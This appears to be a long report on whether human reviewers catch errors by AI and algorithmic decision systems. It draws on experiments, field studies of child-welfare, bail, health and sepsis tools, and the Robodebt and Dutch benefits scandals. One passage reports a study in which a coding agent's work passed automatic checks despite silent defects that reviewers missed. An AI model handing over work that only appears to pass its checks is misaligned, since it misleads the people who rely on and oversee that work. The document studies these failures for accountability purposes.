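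The different numbers of decisions could explain these results more simply. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time will still do better for one group than the other by luck, and the gap tends to shrink as they decide more cases. Chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, close to the observed ones. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but these results give little reason to think that the charts made anyone fairer. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would show whether they did.

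### Withholding the recommendation

Another option is to give reviewers the evidence without an answer. Benk and Miller compared five designs in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, the experiment in which recommendations made people more willing to say yes. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One group had no AI. A second saw only the AI's recommendation, a third saw it with an explanation, and a fourth saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth had help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The AI's recommendations were right 70% of the time.

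Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. To look beneath it, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell yes-cases from no-cases from how much evidence they require before saying yes. The second quantity, the criterion, is

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. This *c* is unrelated to the catch rate in the review formula. A lower value means that less evidence is enough.

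The criterion was about 1.16 without AI. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and adding an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation left it close to the level without AI.

For a hypothetical reviewer of moderate skill (a sensitivity of 1 on the theory's scale), a drop of 0.34 would reduce missed themes from about 75% to 63% and raise false acceptances from 5% to 9%. If half the cases are real, total errors fall from about 40% to 36%. If only one in ten is real, as might happen when police search many people for a suspect, total errors rise from about 12% to 15%. A design that looks harmless in an experiment where half the cases are real could therefore increase errors where most people are innocent.

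Participants who explored the evidence themselves, without a recommendation, took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. Between training and testing, they improved the most at telling the cases apart, but they were not reliably better at it than the other groups.

### Dividing the cases

These remedies involve both a person and an AI in every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) instead asked which cases should go to a person and which to an AI. They used an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true.

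Their method requires measuring one curve, *V*(*x*), the share of cases people get right after seeing the AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that a statement is true. If the AI's estimates are accurate, following it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When the AI's estimate is 95%, following it gives 95% accuracy, so the AI should decide if people who see that estimate get only 88% right. When the estimate is 55%, people should decide if they get 70% right.

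The researchers estimated the curve in one experiment, used it to predict how well five arrangements would perform, and then tested them. Each prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment in those remaining cases added almost nothing, because an uncertain assessment contains little useful information. Where people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's assessment did help, and showing its confidence as one of three levels worked about as well as showing exact figures. That lends some support to the traffic light, provided the confidence behind it is accurate.

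Earlier experiments had rarely tested such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few for a firm result. Their analysis suggests why it could work. Combining people and AI usually improved results when people alone did better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone did better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. The same kind of arrangement did worse than the AI alone on fake hotel reviews, where the AI got 73% right, people 55% and the two together 69%.

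Human review also adds less accuracy as models improve. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people should still receive some cases, but far fewer, and that the AI and people together would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

When the AI and reviewers divide the cases, the remaining errors are in cases that no reviewer sees. If the AI decides 9,000 cases and is right in 97% of them, 270 wrong decisions take effect without review. If the AI is confidently wrong about one group more often than others, members of that group bear more of these errors. The deployer would have to find these errors through appeals or by having staff review a random sample of the automated cases.

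### Correcting an agent's work

An AI agent works in many steps, so a reviewer has to either judge the finished work or intervene along the way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some passed the automatic checks despite a silent defect, and some visibly failed them. Participants readily recognised the failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they either ran generic checks that could not expose the defect or misread evidence of it. In earlier interviews for the same project, one person recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it".

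Tests designed to expose likely defects could plausibly help, but someone has to think of the defect first. A reviewer's confidence and the number of checks they run are poor signs that the work is sound.

Once an error is noticed, correcting it also depends on the feedback the AI system gets. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases to AI systems in stages, revealing only what doctors could have known at each point. In 150 cases where a system had made a serious mistake, they gave it different kinds of feedback after the first such mistake and let it continue. Telling the system only to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the mistakes, while a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 73.6%.

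However, new potentially unsafe decisions soon followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. Overall, the system recovered to a medically defensible course in 56% of cases after a detailed correction and 15% after a bare rejection. A reviewer who gives a detailed correction without checking what the system does next will therefore often leave the patient's plan unsafe. The experiment involved no real patients, and the corrections were ready-made. In practice, a reviewer has to know the right answer and take the time to write it down, and Beck and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors when they also had to supply the correct figure.

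### Choosing among the remedies

Dividing the cases between people and the AI has the best experimental support, because its designers predicted the results and counted right answers as well as wrong ones. It suits deployers that learn the correct answer in enough cases to measure when people outperform the AI. A fact-checking service can do that, but a benefits agency with no reliable record of which refusals were mistaken cannot. The law or public opinion may also require a person to decide anyway.

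Where people must decide every case, confidence signals are the most promising addition, though the evidence from physicians comes from one trial with planted errors. A deployer could test the signals on the system's past mistakes before relying on them. Warnings are simple enough to be worth adding, but the third warning experiment does not support relying on them while the AI's answer is on the screen. There is little evidence that explanations alone help reviewers catch errors. For agents, detailed corrections work much better than rejection, provided that someone also checks the next steps.

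## Field studies and audits of systems in use

Researchers who study real decisions cannot plant a wrong output in a child-abuse case or a bail hearing. They have to find cases where a system went wrong by accident, where courts assigned cases more or less at random, or where records show what an output should have been. The decision-makers in these studies have training, real responsibility and often long experience.

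### Call workers and a miscalculated score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores most reports from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

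*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a fault in this child welfare screening tool. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score could omit a family's earlier contact with child welfare. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Two reports could have the same displayed score even though one should have scored higher. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated both equally often.

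Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers resisted inflated scores less well. When the screen wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they went ahead with it in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all reports labelled mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller described. For displayed scores below the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted scores that were too high. They cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland that found the opposite pattern: judges tended to discount recommendations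 that were too harsh but went along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

The Allegheny workers resisted the tool's errors while still using it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterward their choices matched its scores more closely. Among reports for which investigation should have been mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

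The county learns what an investigation would find only if it carries one out, a problem known as selective labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using the recalculated score as the standard, because it exists for dropped reports too. The comparison therefore measures agreement with a properly working model, not with the truth. Outcomes for the investigated families suggest that the workers recognised real risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

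The fault did not affect cases at random, and most of the resulting errors were small. Workers also did not have to notice that a score was wrong, because they could listen to the caller and open the family's file, which still held the correct information. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff hired later would do as well.

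The workers compensated for the fault in individual cases, but there is no sign in the 17 months of data that they discovered it. The tool showed them a score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the false zeros if the tool had displayed the inputs, but might also have trusted that summary and stopped opening the files.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

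In many US courts, an algorithm gives judges a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that when judges in one US city overrode such an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but lose the better decisions of the few who outperform the algorithm.

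To deal with selective labels, their study uses one of a family of designs that rely on courts assigning cases almost at random to stricter and more lenient judges. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court or commit a crime, and the more lenient judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The ten additional releases led to four additional failures, so people whom only the lenient judge would release fail about 40% of the time. By comparing many judges, researchers can learn about the defendants whom most judges detain. In this simple form, the method assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter one would, which may not hold if the two worry about different kinds of defendant.

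Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a score based on age and nine facts about a person's criminal history. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature alone. The judge saw the PSA in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

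| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the PSA recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but hardly changed how often the judge demanded bail. The rate of wrong decisions did not change either. Random assignment lets the researchers measure the difference in that rate despite selective labels, for the same reason as in the trial of lending decisions that D'Amour describes.

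The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have compared with the judge. The range was still informative, partly because the PSA was harsher than the judge. In 357 cases the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, so the person's later behaviour is known. The judge required bail when the PSA recommended release in only 159 cases, and for those the outcome of a release is unknown. The PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

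This seems to contradict the finding that most judges make poor overrides. The studies differ in their places, judges and algorithms, and also in their comparisons, since Angelova and colleagues looked at overrides judge by judge. The standard of accuracy may also matter. If unnecessary bail and a release that ends in a new crime count as equally bad, release is the better choice whenever the risk is below 50%, which favours a lenient judge over a cautious formula. A court that considered a violent crime far worse than unnecessary bail could rank the judge and the formula differently.

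*Triage Score* (2026) applies a third approach to selective labels in a newer Utah trial of the PSA. Its data contain all the information available to the judges, including the written statements police use to justify an arrest. The study can therefore compare released and detained people with similar files, provided that nothing outside the files influenced the judge.

Recommendations can have larger effects on close decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. The judges were therefore responding to more than information about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation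 changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

Public scrutiny also changes how judges use the advice, but does not improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. A review of this research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

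A modest average effect can hide bias in who benefits. Albright's earlier study of Kentucky, as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Selective adherence would produce this difference in overrides, although judges may also have had information that the researchers lacked. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no racial difference in overrides that would have added to existing disparities.

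### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Hospitals and insurers in the US use algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses to enrol in programmes that give extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used algorithm that affected millions of patients. They compared its risk scores with signs of illness in patients' records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

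The bias arose because the developer had the algorithm predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but the second struggles to get appointments, so next year's care will cost $12,000 for the first and $8,000 for the second. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower.

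Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that checked the algorithm against actual costs would have missed the disparity, because cost was itself the faulty stand-in for medical need. A doctor could see that one patient was sicker than the score suggested, but would need to compare many patients with similar scores to discover that the errors were related to race.

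The researchers took their results to the developer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data. Together they tried a new version that kept the same model and data but predicted a combination of health and cost. This cut the bias, measured as the excess illness among Black patients at a given score, by 84%. Choosing a better outcome to predict can therefore remove most of a bias without a new kind of model, though only the developer could make that change for every customer. The result does not establish how many hospitals adopted the new version, or whether anyone went back to the patients whom the old scores had passed over.

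### The Epic sepsis model from 2018 to 2026

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published a test of the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

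Later tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely reason for the gap between Epic's tests and outside ones is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning at that point can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor new information. Epic also did not use a clinical definition of sepsis as its outcome label.

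In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these problems and that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It performed better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The 2021 figures are therefore a poor guide to the current version.

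Many alerts are still false because few patients develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the sites using the threshold that caught 60% of cases at each. By their figures, for every 1,000 visits at Michigan, the model would catch about 25 of 41 sepsis cases and wrongly flag about 160 other patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it would catch 11 of 18 and wrongly flag about 40. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

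The model also gave no reliable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count result. Wong and colleagues therefore left out those who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. An estimate of how many cases a hospital will catch has to include them. If they make up 30% of cases and the model catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of all cases.

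The outcome labels also have a weakness, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A case that everyone missed and left untreated would not count as an error by the model. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived and all four systems had already used the old alerts.

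In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For almost six months, it scored patients without showing the results to staff. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the number of cases among the 198,494 visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89. It fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a lactate test, which they often use to check for sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore come at a stage when doctors are already investigating. Counting only predictions made before antibiotic or blood culture orders did not reduce the AUC.

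Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Hospitals have also been slow to adopt the corrected version. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released it, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. A developer can replace a model centrally, but each hospital group had to adopt this new version and train it on its own data. Hospitals often adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, so some may not know how the old version performs.

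### Whether doctors keep the skill to correct

The Allegheny workers could compensate for bad scores partly because they had learned to do the job without them. If people lose such skills while using AI, which researchers call deskilling, human review could weaken over time even if the system stays the same.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Afterwards the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had each performed more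 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the missing ones seem to have been less serious.

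The before-and-after comparison does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that fatigue or haste alone could have led doctors to find less. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways the data do not show, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the time of year as another possible cause. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could mean only that chance had raised their rates in the first period.

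After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with it, which was also below the earlier 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would explain lower rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could explain them too, if doctors had become less attentive in general. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may even make AI look better than it is in randomised trials, because the doctors working without AI may already have lost some of their skill.

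A larger trial found no such loss among 13 Norwegian doctors, whom it followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
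| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed reliably better or worse after using AI than before. For experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in detection of smaller ones. The Norwegian doctors used AI in one block, often for about 100 examinations, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it.

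A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues had a similar result to the Norwegian trial. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers report that doctors with high detection rates maintained their improved performance in examinations without AI, and suggest that they may have learned from the software. They were replying to a letter by Henry and East, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), which raises a different concern. Doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it, perhaps because the software drew their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team replies that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers, mostly too large to overlook, and that the two groups of patients probably differed.

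The evidence for deskilling is therefore weak so far, and Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating. None of these studies tested whether doctors became worse at correcting the software's mistakes while it was on. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Both measures would help settle the question, because a hospital that always keeps the system on cannot measure what its doctors would find without it.

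### How the field compares with the laboratory

The call workers resisted wrong outputs better than most participants in the experiments, probably because they had evidence that the fault did not affect. In the mammography experiments, the reader and the software judged the same image. The Allegheny result therefore supports human review most clearly for technical faults that leave the reviewer's own information intact. It is weaker support for human review of a model that has learned the same prejudice as its users.

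The judges' overrides look more like the behavior in the experiments where radiologists and tutors gave good advice too little weight. Being responsible for real decisions did not correct this, and the election study suggests that public pressure can make judges follow an algorithm more without using it better. A minority of judges did improve decisions with their overrides, which an experiment that reports only averages would miss. A court could look for such judges in its own records, but it would need many cases per judge and a way to handle the missing outcomes.

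Field and laboratory findings are most consistent with each other on biases that appear only when someone compares many cases, as in the hiring experiment. Researchers found the health algorithm's bias and the original sepsis model's poor performance by linking thousands of outputs to medical records. Finding these problems did not require much better judgment than the users had, but it did require data and time that no individual reviewer was given.

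Published field studies probably overstate how well deployers behave, because researchers depend on organisations that share their data. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that technical faults like Allegheny County's are common, and that the county was unusual in disclosing one.

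## Inquiry and court records: welfare benefits

Inquiry and court records, and related reporting, show how long agencies kept making an error after someone first pointed it out. The best-documented cases concern welfare benefits in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa.

### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. People on unemployment benefit reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depended on that figure. The tax office often had only an annual total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated any excess over what the person had reported as undeclared income.

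Suppose a woman earns A$20,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports no earnings. Averaging the A$20,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$769 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no income. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she would seem to have been overpaid about A$335 each fortnight. The government would demand about A$4,350 from her, although she owed nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but that does not reduce the alleged debt, because she claimed no benefits then.

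The average would have been right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging failed people without standard full-time hours. It was especially bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning. It is still relevant to how organisations correct AI outputs, because its result became an accusation, much as a fraud score can. It also tests the common explanation that correction is slow because nobody can see inside the model, since anyone with a calculator could have reproduced Robodebt's mistake.

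Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch would normally look for evidence of what the person had earned, for instance by asking the employer. Under the scheme, the department removed most of the human review and wrote to the person instead, asking them to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the department used the average. In practice, people had to show that they did not owe the money, although the government was supposed to prove the debt.

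In late 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that this kind of averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Royal Commission later found that the proposal put to ministers omitted any mention of averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. Once the letters went out, recipients, community lawyers and journalists objected. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he raised the problem in 2017, when he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

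In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed federal agencies' decisions, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. Many similar rulings followed, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions, and each one settled only the case before it. The department could have appealed to the second tier, where a ruling would have been public and more influential, but it accepted the individual defeats and kept averaging everyone else's income. People who won had their debts cancelled or recalculated, while others with identical debts never learned that the argument had succeeded.

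Other checks failed too. The Royal Commission found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. A law firm told the department in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, ministers ignored or dismissed such concerns for almost five years. The statement comes from the party that replaced those ministers in government, but the dates of the advice and the tribunal rulings support it.

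Two women backed by Victoria Legal Aid took the government to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first woman's debt after she sued, which left little for the court to decide. In November 2019 the government conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid. The department stopped raising debts from averages alone that month.

By then, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A 2020 settlement worth A$1.2 billion consisted of refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation.

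The Royal Commission sat from 2022 to 2023 and uncovered evidence the court did not have when it approved that settlement. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, wrote in her preface that she had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy and was startled by how much else had gone wrong (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). According to SBS, Holmes did not recommend a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, and preferred higher benefits for everyone.

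A second class action then relied on the new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a A$475 million settlement in June 2026 for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Parliament passed a law in September exempting the money from tax and from benefit income tests, so that compensation would not reduce anyone's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the payment deadline. Someone who received a false debt notice in 2016 may have waited ten years for full compensation.

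### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims it if they turn out not to have qualified. From 2013, its benefits office used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk. The model was trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The office sent the new applications with the highest scores to staff for checking.

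One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because parents did not need to be Dutch to qualify. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that Dutch officials received high-risk cases with no information about why the model had selected them. They knew only that something was supposedly wrong, and had to ask the parents to prove otherwise. Call workers in Allegheny County also saw a score without its inputs, but they could listen to a caller describe the family. DWP staff have less reason to be suspicious than the Dutch officials did, because they do not know when a model has selected a request for an advance.

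Besides using the model, the tax authority investigated childcare agencies for fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used them. In the best-known investigation, which began in 2014, it cut off more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.

The bills were large because officials and judges then read the law strictly. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove that they had paid their full share lost the entire allowance for the year. A mother who received €10,000, owed €2,000 towards the cost and had receipts for €1,900 would have had to repay the full €10,000. A proportionate rule might have reclaimed €500, because 5% of her share was missing. The tax authority also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

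The model therefore helped determine which parents were checked under this law, and the law set the consequences of a mistake. If the tax authority had selected the same number of parents at random, foreign nationals would have been at less risk, but the law would still have ruined some of the families selected. Under a milder law, the same model would still have discriminated, but wrongly flagged parents would mostly have faced paperwork and small bills. Nobody can work out the model's share of the harm from the compensation figures, because the compensation rules did not depend on whether a model had selected the parent.

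Parents and their lawyers objected from the start. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that summer. But parents who sued usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, kept upholding the strict reading. It had the power to correct the practice, unlike the Australian tribunal members who had found the error but whose rulings applied only to the case before them.

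That changed after journalists and a few members of parliament spent much of 2018 and 2019 extracting documents from the government. The tax authority dropped nationality from the model in 2018, and the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

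The repair effort has been very large and has made errors of its own. According to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025. Recognised victims get at least €30,000. The average is about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion by the same date, according to answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house.

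Some of that money probably went to the wrong people. An investigation by the newspaper NRC, summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), found that at least 20,000 of about 44,000 compensated parents were not victims. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people close to the operation. The government accepted these parents as victims because the tax authority appeared to have stopped their allowance without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records of those letters existed, but successive ministers prevented staff assessing the claims from using the records. At €30,000 or more each, the wrong payments would total at least €600 million.

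The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry has no plan to reassess the files or reclaim the money. After wrongly accusing so many parents, politicians feared being seen to do it again, and their caution delayed help for the real victims.

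The quick first check of applications may also have missed many people. Official answers reproduced on berthub.eu show that it turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, and that another 92 gained recognition only after a formal objection. These are not all proven false negatives. If NRC is right about the full assessment, some of the 14,805 may have been recognised wrongly.

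Palmen, now the junior minister in charge of the repair, has warned that the government may miss its target of making every parent with further losses an offer by the end of 2027. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), four in five of these parents choose to tell their story to a foundation, which settles about 300 cases a month but would need to settle 675. An online route can produce an offer within a month, compared with about three months at the foundation.

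Money also cannot undo some decisions that other authorities made while families were in debt. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to re-examine the cases of children removed from their homes, but is not doing so for now. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

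### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the grant system automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated result as final.

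The bank check could count any deposit as income. A woman with no earnings who borrowed R700 from her cousin, or received R700 for a neighbour without a bank account, could exceed the R624 monthly income limit and lose the grant. Like Robodebt, the system used a rough stand-in for income and left the applicant to deal with the consequences.

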